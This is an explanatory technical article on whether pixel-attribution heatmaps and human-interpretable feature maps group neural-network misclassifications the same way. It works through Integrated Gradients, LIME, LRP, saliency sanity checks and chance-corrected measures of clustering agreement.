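# Do pixel attributions and human-interpretable features agree about why neural networks misclassify?

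## Two ways of explaining a misclassification

A neural network classifier learns from labelled examples to assign new inputs to classes. For example, it might sort images of handwritten digits into the numerals 0 to 9, or film reviews into "positive" and "negative". Even an accurate classifier gets some inputs wrong, and it returns only a label and a score, which don't explain the error. Software engineers call any unexpected output a misbehaviour, and they use two kinds of explanation to look for its cause. A low-level explanation scores the raw elements of the input, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a text, by their effect on the output. A high-level explanation describes the whole input by properties that people can name and measure, such as the thickness of a pen stroke. It is still an open question whether the two lead an engineer to the same account of why a network fails.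 Most of the direct evidence dates from 2020 to 2023 and concerns small image and text classifiers.

Pixel heatmaps and high-level features can describe the same error differently. In *An Empirical Study on Low- and High-Level Explanations of Deep Learning Misbehaviours*, Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella (2023) trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, each a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels. The network labels 99.8% of the test digits correctly, but it mistakes one particular 5 for another digit. The heatmap for that image, which shows a score for every pixel, highlights pixels on the left that round off the upper part of the 5 and pixels on the right that close the curve, so that the top looks like the top of a 9. The high-level explanation gives three numbers for the same image, which measure the boldness of the stroke, the lean of the digit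 and the gaps in the line. Both descriptions are accurate, but none of the three numbers measures whether a loop is closed, so an engineer who had only the numbers would probably look for the fault somewhere else.

### From a prediction to a heatmap

An attribution is the score that a method gives to one input element. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the attribution problem for a network $F$, an input $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ and a baseline $x'$, an input that represents the absence of any signal. For images, the baseline is usually a black picture. The definition includes a baseline because people decide whether something is a cause by imagining the case without it.

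The gradient, meaning the rate at which the output changes as one pixel changes, can fail as an attribution even in a very simple network, such as one with a single input and the output $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ receives no attribution, although moving $x$ from its baseline of 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore require *sensitivity*, which means that if the input and baseline differ in one element and the outputs differ too, that element must receive a nonzero attribution. They also require *implementation invariance*, which means that two networks with the same output for every input must yield the same attributions, even if they compute that output differently.

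Their own method, Integrated Gradients, meets both requirements. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, takes the gradient at each point on the way, and accumulates the results:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-input example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. The integral is therefore 1/2, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the output. Attributions always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over a few dozen steps. When applied to the score of the wrong class, the method divides the difference between that score and its value for a black image among the pixels.

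Because of the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, a pixel that is black in both the input and the baseline gets an attribution of zero, whatever the network does with it. MNIST digits are light strokes on a dark background, so with a black baseline the heatmap cannot highlight a gap in a stroke, even if the gap caused the misclassification.

The axioms only partly settle which heatmap is right. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that treats interchangeable inputs alike, but they concede that averaging over many paths gives another well-behaved method with different answers. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients credits $x_1$ with the whole change, while the averaging method splits it equally. They call the choice between these results somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*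 (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, notes that later work has derived Integrated Gradients from several other sets of axioms, but that every derivation fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

A different route treats the network as a black box. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, first cuts the image into super-pixels, which are patches of adjoining, similar pixels. It then makes many altered copies of the image, each with a random selection of patches greyed out, and records the network's output for each copy. Finally it fits a linear model $g$ that predicts those outputs from the presence or absence of each patch, by minimising

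$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros recording which patches it keeps, and the weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the copy differs more from the original. The fitted coefficients are the attributions, and limiting their number keeps the explanation short. For text, words replace patches.

LIME's result holds only for inputs close to the one being explained, and it depends on choices unrelated to the network, such as what replaces the missing regions. *GLIME* (2023), which proposes a way to stabilise the method, lists black, blurred and average-coloured patches as common replacements. Two runs on the same image can also differ because the copies are random. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves note a more basic limit, which is that no selection of patches can explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", since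 the tone belongs to the whole picture.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, works backwards through the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the output score and treat it as a quantity of "relevance" to hand down. Each neuron $k$ passes its relevance $R_k$ to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

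$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of its connection to $k$. Suppose the output neuron scores 0.9 and two neurons contribute 2 and 1 to it. They receive 0.6 and 0.3. A neuron that feeds several others adds up what it gets from each, and the process repeats until it reaches the pixels. The total stays the same at every layer. A neuron that pushed against the overall trend receives relevance of the opposite sign, so the final heatmap can show evidence for a class as well as evidence against it. *What is relevant in a text document?* carries the procedure over to words.

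Many different heatmaps can satisfy conservation. Bach and colleagues give an example of a rule that conserves relevance but assigns every input the same sign as the prediction, which is rarely believable. They present LRP as a set of constraints that several algorithms can satisfy. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP violates implementation invariance, so two networks that give the same output for every input can produce different heatmaps. How much this matters depends on the purpose. An engineer debugging one particular network may want to know about its inner neurons, and LRP gives each of them a relevance score. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, chose LRP partly for this reason. Their tool, HUDD, groups failing images by heatmaps of the network's inner layers.

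### From a digit to a cell in a feature map

The high-level explanations in the 2023 comparison come from feature maps. A feature map is a grid whose axes are interpretable features, which are measurable properties that people can easily understand, and whose cells hold the inputs with the corresponding values. Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021) built such maps with a test generator called DeepHyperion. It converts real digits into curves, moves the curves' control points slightly to make new digits, and runs the classifier on each one. In each cell, it keeps the digit that comes closest to being misclassified or, if any are misclassified, the one misclassified by the widest margin. This is meant to spread the failures over as much of the map as possible, whereas an ordinary search might find the same weakness repeatedly.

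Three of the researchers chose the axes by looking at 30 MNIST images in a pilot round, with two of them rating each image, and writing down the properties that seemed to distinguish the digits. They listed boldness, smoothness and discontinuity, and added rotation when they met to settle disagreements. They then rated 600 more images on a five-step scale and looked for a formula that tracked each set of ratings. The best formula correlated with the ratings at 0.90 for discontinuity, 0.67 for boldness and 0.43 for rotation. They dropped smoothness because the raters came within one step of each other on only 66% of the pilot images and the best formula reached a correlation of only 0.05. The rotation formula accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the ratings, so a digit's computed orientation is only a loose stand-in for its visible tilt.

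For film reviews, Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella defined three features of their own, all word counts. The table shows how a program computes each of the six features.

| Input | Feature | Property it stands for | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Luminosity | Boldness of the stroke | Number of pixels brighter than 127 on a scale from 0 to 255 |
| Digit | Orientation | Rotation | Slope of a straight line fitted to all non-black pixels |
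| Digit | Moves | Discontinuity | Sum of the distances between consecutive segments of the stroke; connected segments add zero |
| Review | Positive words | Positive wording | Number of words that the English Opinion Lexicon lists as positive |
| Review | Negative words | Negative wording | Number of words that the same lexicon lists as negative |
| Review | Verbs | Complexity of the text | Number of words that an automatic grammatical tagger marks as verbs |

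To place an input in the map, a program divides the observed range of each feature into equal intervals and finds the interval that contains the input's value. If luminosity runs from 0 to 200 and the axis has five intervals, a digit with 90 light pixels has the coordinate $5 \times 90 / 200 = 2.25$. This puts it in the third interval, which is number 2 because counting starts at zero. Three features with five intervals each give 125 possible cells.

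A cell by itself only describes the digits in it. A thin stroke helps explain an error when the classifier gets thin digits wrong more often than others. In the DeepHyperion work, Zohdinasab and colleagues measure this as the share of generated inputs in a cell that the classifier gets wrong. They count a combination of features as failure-prone when the share exceeds 0.8 and the lower end of its confidence interval exceeds 0.65. An example map in Zohdinasab's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems*, shows the sort of pattern an engineer hopes for, with the classifier having trouble along the whole row of thin strokes and also with bold strokes that are moderately broken. The thesis also introduces a tool that extracts features automatically from a trained network, which saves the experts work but produces features without ready-made names.

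### Why engineers group failures

An engineer with five hundred misclassified images could study a heatmap for each one. Fahmy and colleagues, who worked with a supplier of in-car sensing systems, describe this practice as expensive and error-prone. They also object to it on safety grounds. Automotive standards require manufacturers to identify the situations in which a system is unsafe, and these situations may be rare in the test set. In their example, a simulator generates images of drivers' eyes with the head turned at various angles, but very few show the head turned so far that one eye almost disappears. A gaze detector can fail on those images and still have excellent average accuracy, and an engineer who examines failures one by one may never notice what those failures have in common.

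Grouping is meant to make such cases visible. Fahmy and colleagues define a root cause as a source of a defect whose removal reduces or removes the defect, and a root cause cluster as a group of failing images that share a root cause. Engineers can also use a cluster to guide the repair, by collecting more images of that type and retraining the network on them. This approach assumes that images with similar heatmaps fail for the same reason, which is a reasonable guess, but similar heatmaps do not prove it.

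Groups are also the only basis for comparing the two kinds of explanation. The heatmap of an MNIST digit is a list of 784 attributions, while its high-level explanation is a count of pixels, a slope and a distance. There is no sensible way to measure how different the two are, but both can be used to sort a set of misclassified digits into groups. A clustering algorithm puts digits with similar heatmaps together, and each cell of a feature map is already a group. In their 2023 comparison, Zohdinasab and colleagues therefore count two techniques as similar if they group the same inputs in much the same way, and as different otherwise.

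Comparing only the groups ignores the content of the explanations. Suppose all the thin 5s in a sample also have a closed upper loop. Heatmaps that highlight the loop and a map that records thin strokes would then produce the same group, but the two explanations would give an engineer different ideas about what to fix.

### Three meanings of "agree"

Researchers have tested at least three different things that could be called "agreement." One test, the comparison of groupings, checks whether two techniques divide the same failing inputs in the same way. It doesn't require knowing the true cause of the failures, so it is easy to run on any classifier. For the same reason, it cannot show that either technique is right, since two groupings can match closely and both miss the cause.

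Another test is whether the techniques recover the same known cause. The experimenter must know the cause beforehand, either because a simulator recorded each image's properties (such as the angle of a head) or because someone added a defect such as blur to ordinary images. Techniques that both pass this test have found something real, but they may still group the images quite differently. For example, one might split the blurred images into six small groups while the other keeps them in a single large one.

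The remaining sense of agreement is whether people who are shown several explanations of one error accept the same ones. This depends on plausibility, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines as how convincing an explanation is to humans. The paper separates plausibility from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. An explanation can have either property without the other, and the paper warns that a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst outcome. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility does not depend on the model being correct, so the concept also applies to errors. For example, a person can be convinced that a network classified a 5 as a 9 because a loop was closed, but only an experiment on the network can show whether it would classify the digit correctly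 with the loop reopened.

Faithfulness is harder to check than plausibility. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because every empirical test they could think of mixed up artefacts of altering the input, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method. This problem is worst for misclassified inputs, because the model is wrong by definition and a strange heatmap may accurately show a strange computation. Many researchers assume that faithfulness and plausibility conflict. *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (2024) disputes this for text classifiers and suggests that a method could do well on both. However, its plausibility benchmark consists of explanations written by GPT-4, which are weak evidence of what human readers would accept.

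## Why heatmaps and interpretable features can group the same errors differently

A heatmap and a feature map can both describe a classifier correctly and still sort its errors into different groups. This happens even in a model small enough to work out by hand. Suppose an image is a row of six pixels, each either dark (0) or light (1), and the model's score is the sum of the six. The model accepts an image as a digit if the score is at least 4. It wrongly rejects these three:

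$$A = (1,1,0,0,0,0), \quad B = (0,0,0,0,1,1), \quad C = (1,1,1,0,0,0)$$

The gradient of the score is 1 for every pixel at every point on the path from the baseline to the input. The baseline is six zeros, so Integrated Gradients gives each pixel an attribution equal to its value, and the heatmap is a copy of the image. The attributions add up to 2, 2 and 3, which are the three scores.

Grouping the heatmaps requires a distance between them. Zohdinasab and colleagues take the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between matching pixels. HUDD uses the same distance, according to Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*. For the three small images it gives

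$$d(A,B) = \sqrt{4} = 2, \quad d(A,C) = \sqrt{1} = 1, \quad d(B,C) = \sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$$

A clustering algorithm that has to form two groups will put A with C and leave B alone. The obvious interpretable feature is total ink, the equivalent of luminosity in the digit maps. Total ink is 2 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C, so clustering on it puts A with B and leaves C alone.

Both explanations are correct in this example, since the model uses only total ink, which the feature measures, and the attributions are exact. A disagreement between the groupings therefore doesn't show that either explanation is wrong. Here the groupings disagree because the distance compares the heatmaps pixel by pixel. A and B have no light pixel in common, so they end up far apart, although the model gives them the same score. An engineer who summed each heatmap before comparing them would recover total ink and get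 the same groups as the feature map, but she would have to know already that only the sum mattered.

### Position, blur and missing strokes

The dependence on position is a general one. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, consider a model $f$ whose output stays the same under a transformation $g$ of the input, such as a shift to the right, so that $f(gx) = f(x)$. A heatmap $e$ that describes this model faithfully has to move with the image, because the pixels that matter have moved:

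$$e(gx) = g\,e(x)$$

Shifting an image should not change the list of concepts present in it, $e(gx) = e(x)$, because a shift adds and removes nothing. Likewise, as long as the whole digit stays in the frame, a shift does not change the three digit features, which are the number of light pixels, the slope of the fitted line and the gaps between segments.

Shifting a stroke produces a large Euclidean distance between heatmaps. For example, suppose a model again adds up the pixels, and a larger image contains a vertical stroke 20 pixels long and one pixel wide. Moving the stroke one column to the right leaves the score unchanged, but the old and new heatmaps no longer overlap, so the distance between them is $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$. Erasing half the stroke halves the score, yet the distance is only $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$. MNIST digits are roughly centred, which removes most shifts of a whole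 digit, but people still draw loops and gaps at different heights.

Real heatmaps can also fail to move with the image as they should. Crabbé and van der Schaar show a case in which a classifier gives a T-shirt image exactly the same probability before and after a transformation, yet Gradient SHAP, another attribution method, highlights different parts of the shirt. Faulty attributions may therefore cause some of the disagreement between groupings, but we can't tell how much from the groupings alone.

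Word choice affects text heatmaps in the way that position affects image heatmaps. The film-review heatmaps in the 2023 comparison have 10,000 entries, one for each word in the vocabulary, so word order does not affect the distance between them. But suppose a classifier misreads one favourable review because it contains "awful" and another because it contains "dreadful". The two attributions fall in different entries, so the heatmaps are as far apart as if the words were unrelated, while a count of negative words treats both reviews alike.

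Some causes of failure, such as blur and poor lighting, have no position because they affect the whole image, much like the sepia tone that no selection of patches can explain. Suppose poor lighting halves the brightness of A and B in the six-pixel example, giving $A' = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0)$ and $B' = (0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5)$. The distance from A to A′ is about 0.71, while the two dim images are 1 apart. Clustering the four heatmaps therefore groups A with A′ and B with B′, by where the light pixels are. Clustering by total ink instead groups the two dim images, which share a defect.

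A missing stroke causes a different difficulty, because with a black baseline the missing pixels get zero attribution. In the summing model again, a digit could have three pixels missing at the top and a copy could have three missing at the bottom. Each broken digit's heatmap is $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.7$ from the intact digit's, but the two are $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.4$ from each other, so each is closer to the intact digit than to the other broken one. The moves feature measures gaps directly and would give the two broken digits similar values. Changing the baseline doesn't help. A white baseline gives the gap an attribution of −1, but it also lowers every other pixel's attribution by 1, so all the distances stay the same.

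Heatmaps can also group errors that have different causes. Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, point out that a heatmap shows where in an image a network detected something but not what it detected. Two misread 5s might both have high attributions at the upper right, one because the stroke closes a loop and the other because the stroke is too thick. Feature maps omit location instead, since luminosity measures how much ink there is but not where it is.

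Herdt and Otero Baguer's main experiment suggests that people can't reliably tell what a network detected by looking at the highlighted region. For each of 1,000 object classes, they identified six internal patterns that supported the class in ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. They matched each pattern to a small crop from a photograph that the network had assigned to another class, then joined the six crops into one image. ResNet50 assigned the composite to the intended class for 71% of the classes when the patterns came from its last convolutional layer, and for 30% when they came from an earlier one. The crops for "basketball" included pieces of photographs that the network had labelled as a racket and a wooden spoon. These composites look nothing like ordinary photographs, and the 71% rate fell to 43% for a version of the network trained to resist adversarial changes. Still, few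 people shown a highlighted patch of a supposed spoon would guess that the network treats it as evidence for a basketball.

### What changes when the weights change

Interpretable features have a different limit because they contain no information about the model. Zohdinasab and colleagues distinguish structural features, which describe the input, from behavioural features, which describe the system's output. All six features in their comparison are structural. They are computed from the image or text alone, so replacing all the classifier's weights would change which inputs it misclassifies but leave every input in the same cell.

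Suppose a second six-pixel model doubles the left three pixels and ignores the right three. It gives A, B and C scores of 4, 0 and 6, so with the same threshold it rejects only B. The ink cells are still {A, B} and {C}. An engineer looking at these cells would see one failure among the two images with the least ink, and might conclude that the model has trouble with faint images. The heatmap for B is a better clue because it is now zero everywhere, which shows that no light pixel in B affected the score. Feature cells show where failures occur but not what the model used, although a feature that recorded the ink's position would have exposed this fault.

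Heatmaps, by contrast, should change when the weights change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* ("saliency map" is another name for a heatmap). They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random values, layer by layer from the output, and compared the heatmaps before and after. Plain gradient heatmaps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same heatmap even when every weight was random, so an engineer can't use it to debug the network. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a classifier.

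With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute size of their attributions stayed similar. But when they ranked pixels by signed attribution, the rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. They say the outline survives because the method multiplies by the input, which dominates the heatmap when most of the image is black, as in MNIST. Heatmaps from networks they trained on randomly shuffled MNIST labels also traced the digit, and they warn that an analyst could mistake such heatmaps for legitimate explanations.

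Because the black background gets no attribution under any weights, clusters of MNIST heatmaps may partly reflect digit shapes, and may persist when the weights change, much as feature cells do. Clustering the heatmaps of an untrained copy of the network would test this by showing how much of the original grouping remains, but the 2023 comparison doesn't include this control.

Later researchers still agreed that an explanation should depend on the weights, but many came to doubt that the test can rank methods. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of task distorts the results. The digit is the only object in an MNIST image, so maps for trained and random networks may well both highlight it, and this resemblance doesn't count against the attribution method. When the researchers trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of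 a digit was missing, its Guided Backpropagation maps clearly differed from a random network's. Both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient pass this modified check, so Yona and Greenfeld suspect it is too weak to distinguish between methods.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, compared the randomisation test with an occlusion test, which blurs the regions with the highest attributions first and measures how the output changes. Guided Backpropagation did worse than the gradient and Integrated Gradients in the randomisation test, but in the occlusion test it and several versions of LRP did much better than both. Binder and colleagues traced the conflict to two problems with the randomisation test. First, it rewards low similarity between the heatmaps from before and after randomisation, so a method that produced random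 noise would get an excellent score. Second, it randomises from the output downwards, which leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the grass stays irrelevant however the layers above are randomised, and a faithful heatmap has to keep showing it as irrelevant.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) presents two versions of the test meant to repair it. The first averages each heatmap over 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing. This reduced the largest difference in similarity between methods from about 0.50 to 0.46 on one network and from 0.38 to 0.34 on another, so noise seems to explain only a small part of the original differences. The second replaces the comparison of heatmaps with a measure of how much more disordered a heatmap becomes when all the weights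 are random.

Researchers still use the test in 2026, mostly as one diagnostic among several. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) describes it as complementary, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats passing it as necessary but not sufficient for a method to count as an explanation. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which covers weather models, adds a comparison between each heatmap and its input. This checks more directly whether the heatmap copies the input, and it would suit MNIST well.

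The result can also depend on how similarity is measured. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a small study of medical image classifiers, one type of heatmap kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 (1 means that two maps are proportional) with the original after full randomisation. But the most important tenth of its patches overlapped with the original tenth by only 0.109, about what chance would give. Clustering heatmaps also requires choosing a similarity measure, and maps that are close by one measure can differ in which regions they mark as most important.

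### What the experiments should find

Researchers can test these arguments by planting a known defect in the images, as later experiments do. If the arguments are right, heatmaps should group failures well when the cause is local, meaning that it covers roughly the same region in every image and the pixels there receive attributions, as with a mask over the mouth in photographs of faces. Heatmaps should do badly when the cause is blur or poor lighting, because the clusters will tend to follow the object's shape and position. Heatmaps of a network's inner layers might avoid part of this problem, since a neuron there can respond to a pattern wherever it occurs.

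Features should easily isolate a whole-image cause if one of the axes measures it, but should miss causes that nobody thought to measure. For example, the digit map could scatter 5s with a closed upper loop over many cells. Adding more axes in advance would only partly help, because going from three features to six would raise the number of cells from 125 to 15,625. Most of a few hundred failing digits would then be alone in their cells.

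Either prediction could be wrong. Heatmap clusters might separate blurred images from dark ones as cleanly as they pick out masked faces, which would mean that position matters less in real networks than in the six-pixel model. A feature map might also isolate a cause it doesn't measure, if that cause correlates with one it does measure.

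## Measuring agreement between two groupings

Testing these predictions requires measuring how closely two groupings of the same inputs match. Counting the inputs that landed in the right cluster doesn't work, because the groupings usually have different numbers of clusters and no heatmap cluster has a designated partner among the cells of the feature map. Zohdinasab and colleagues devised a score for this purpose called Gini similarity. It depends heavily on the number and sizes of the clusters, and in some cases a random grouping would score above 0.8, so the score means little without a baseline.

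### Gini similarity

The score starts from Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed a group is. Take a cluster $D$ from one grouping and label each of its inputs with the cluster that contains it in the other grouping, $A$. If $p_i$ is the share of inputs in $D$ with label $i$, the impurity is

$$GI(D, A) = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

The impurity of $D$ is the probability that two random draws from $D$, with replacement, have different labels. If all the inputs in a cluster have the same label, its impurity is 0. If a cluster has two inputs from one cell and a third from another, its impurity is $1 - (4/9 + 1/9) = 4/9$.

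To score a whole grouping $B$ against $A$, Zohdinasab and colleagues average the impurities of its clusters and subtract the result from 1:

$$GS(B, A) = 1 - \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{k=1}^{|B|} GI(B_k, A)$$

The average is unweighted, so a cluster of two inputs counts as much as a cluster of two hundred. The result also depends on which grouping supplies the clusters and which supplies the labels, so it is computed both ways and the larger value is reported.

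Their worked example compares a grouping A with three clusters and a grouping B with four. The following arrangement of eight inputs yields the impurities they give. Each entry is the number of inputs that a cluster of B shares with a cluster of A.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | Impurity of the B cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| B3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4/9 |
| B4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
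| Impurity of the A cluster | 4/9 | 1/2 | 4/9 | |

The four B clusters have an average impurity of 0.24, which gives a similarity of 0.76. The three A clusters have an average impurity of 0.46, which gives 0.54 (the paper prints 0.53). The reported score is therefore 0.76.

Zohdinasab and colleagues note that a similarity of about 0.65 corresponds to a cluster of 100 inputs in which 23 belong to a different cluster of the other grouping. A score that suggests moderate agreement can also arise by chance when cluster sizes are uneven. If one cell of the feature map held 80% of all inputs and four others held 5% each, a random cluster of 100 inputs would score about 0.65 on average.

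### When one grouping refines the other

Another way to compare groupings is to count the steps needed to turn one into the other. Tzerpos and Holt (1999), in *MoJo*, proposed such a distance for comparing ways of dividing a large software system. It allows two steps, moving one object to a different cluster and joining two clusters, which give MoJo its name. Splitting a cluster requires moving objects out one at a time. The reason, according to slides from York University (2007), is that there is only one way to join two clusters but exponentially many ways to split one.

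Zohdinasab and colleagues reject such distances for two reasons. One is computing time, which they say can grow exponentially in the worst case. This is not a strong objection to MoJo, since Wen and Tzerpos's *An optimal algorithm for MoJo distance* (2003) had already given a polynomial-time algorithm for the exact distance, and the comparison involves only 250 inputs per task.

Their more important objection is that the distance grows when the groupings have different numbers of clusters. Suppose a feature map divides 250 digits into five cells of 50, and the heatmap clusters divide each cell into ten groups of five. No heatmap cluster crosses a cell boundary, but turning the 50 clusters into the five cells still takes 45 joins. Turning the cells into the clusters takes 225 moves, because in each cell one group of five can stay and the other 45 digits must move. Gini similarity gives this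 pair a perfect score of 1.

A measure of agreement arguably should not penalise a grouping that merely refines another. The number of cells in a feature map depends on how many intervals the researchers choose for each axis, whereas the number of heatmap clusters in the 2023 comparison was determined by the clustering algorithm, affinity propagation. A difference between the number of cells and the number of clusters may therefore reflect the settings rather than the explanations. An engineer can also still find thin strokes when they are split across ten clusters, although it takes more work.

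Refinement has drawbacks, though, because fifty clusters take longer to inspect than five, and a pattern shared by five digits is more likely to be a coincidence than one shared by fifty. Zohdinasab and colleagues seem to recognise this, because their criterion for calling two techniques similar also requires nearly the same number of clusters, and they report the counts next to the scores.

### The score of a random grouping

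Gini similarity is always 1 when either grouping is trivial. If one grouping puts each input in its own cluster, all of its clusters are pure. If one grouping puts all the inputs in a single cluster, every input has the same label, so all of the other grouping's clusters are pure. Comparing these two trivial groupings with each other also gives 1, although they disagree about every pair of inputs.

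Less extreme groupings get some of the same unearned credit, and a short derivation shows how much. Suppose the other grouping has cells of sizes $m_1, m_2, \ldots$ that add up to $N$, and someone forms a cluster by picking $n$ of the $N$ inputs at random. Now draw twice from this cluster, as in the definition of impurity. With probability $1/n$ both draws produce the same input, so the labels match. Otherwise they produce two different inputs, which are a random pair from the whole set because the cluster itself is random. Such a pair shares a cell with probability $\sum_i m_i(m_i-1)/(N(N-1))$. The expected score of the cluster is therefore

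$$E\Bigl[\sum_i p_i^2\Bigr] = \frac{1}{n} + \Bigl(1 - \frac{1}{n}\Bigr) \frac{\sum_i m_i(m_i - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Averaging this over all clusters gives the chance level of Gini similarity in one direction. The chance level is higher when clusters are small, because of the $1/n$, and when one cell dominates, because of the sum.

For the 250 misread digits, the Integrated Gradients heatmaps formed 44 clusters. If these are roughly equal, with 30 clusters of six digits and 14 of five, the average of $1/n$ is 0.177. A feature map with a single axis has up to five cells. If each cell holds 50 digits, a random pair shares a cell with probability 0.197, and the chance level is

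$$0.177 + 0.823 \times 0.197 \approx 0.34$$

If the cells instead hold 230, 8, 6, 4 and 2 digits, a random pair shares a cell with probability 0.848, and the chance level rises to about 0.87. Both sets of cell sizes are illustrative, but uneven sizes arise easily. Because the intervals on an axis are equally wide, one digit with an extreme slope widens them all and can leave most of the other digits in the same interval.

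Uneven heatmap clusters also raise the chance level, because the average gives every cluster equal weight. Suppose 30 of the 44 clusters contain one digit each and the other 14 share the remaining 220 digits about equally. The chance level then rises from 0.34 to 0.76, even with five equal cells.

Reporting the higher of the two directions' scores doesn't correct for any of this. With 44 roughly equal clusters and five equal cells, the opposite direction has a chance level of only 0.04, because each cell of 50 digits contains digits from many different clusters. The reported score will therefore almost always come from the direction in which chance agreement is higher.

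A simple remedy is to subtract the chance level and rescale, so that 0 means chance and 1 still means a perfect score. A raw similarity of 0.90 would become $(0.90 - 0.34)/(1 - 0.34) \approx 0.85$ with the equal cells but about 0.20 with the lopsided ones. In the eight-input example, random clusters of the same sizes would score 0.69 on average, so the reported 0.76 becomes 0.24. Zohdinasab and colleagues report the raw scores without a chance level.

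### Measures with a correction for chance

Statisticians met the same problem with the Rand index, which is the share of all pairs of inputs on which two groupings agree. The groupings agree on a pair if they both put the two inputs in the same cluster or both separate them. The eight inputs above form 28 pairs. Both groupings put 2 of these pairs together and both separate 18, so the index is 20/28, or 0.71. Most of this agreement comes from separated pairs, which are common whenever there are many clusters.

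Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009) demonstrated the effect in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*. They fixed one grouping as the true one and, for each number of clusters, generated 10,000 groupings by assigning the points at random. The average Rand index rose steadily with the number of clusters, so a random grouping with seven clusters would tend to score higher than one with three.

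Hubert and Arabie (1985), in *Comparing partitions*, corrected the index by subtracting the value expected by chance. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of inputs shared by cluster $i$ of one grouping and cluster $j$ of the other, and let $P_A$ and $P_B$ be the numbers of pairs that each grouping puts together. The adjusted Rand index is

$$ARI = \frac{\sum_{ij} \binom{n_{ij}}{2} - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_A + P_B) - E}, \qquad E = \frac{P_A P_B}{\binom{N}{2}}$$

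Here $E$ is the average number of pairs that both groupings would put together if someone shuffled the inputs among clusters of the same sizes. In the eight-input example, A puts 7 pairs together and B puts 5, so $E = 7 \times 5/28 = 1.25$. The groupings share 2 pairs, so the adjusted index is $(2 - 1.25)/(6 - 1.25) \approx 0.16$, compared with 0.76 on the other scale. In Vinh and colleagues' experiment, the adjusted index stayed close to zero for any number of clusters.

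Adjusted mutual information, which Vinh and colleagues proposed, applies the same kind of correction to a different quantity. Mutual information measures how much knowing an input's cluster in one grouping reduces the uncertainty about its cluster in the other:

$$I(A, B) = \sum_{ij} \frac{n_{ij}}{N} \log \frac{n_{ij} N}{a_i b_j}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the cluster sizes. The adjusted version subtracts the expected value under shuffling and divides by the largest possible value minus the expected one. There are several candidates for the largest value, all based on entropy, which is the uncertainty about an input's cluster before one knows anything else. Averaging the entropies of the two groupings is a common choice and gives 0.20 for the eight inputs.

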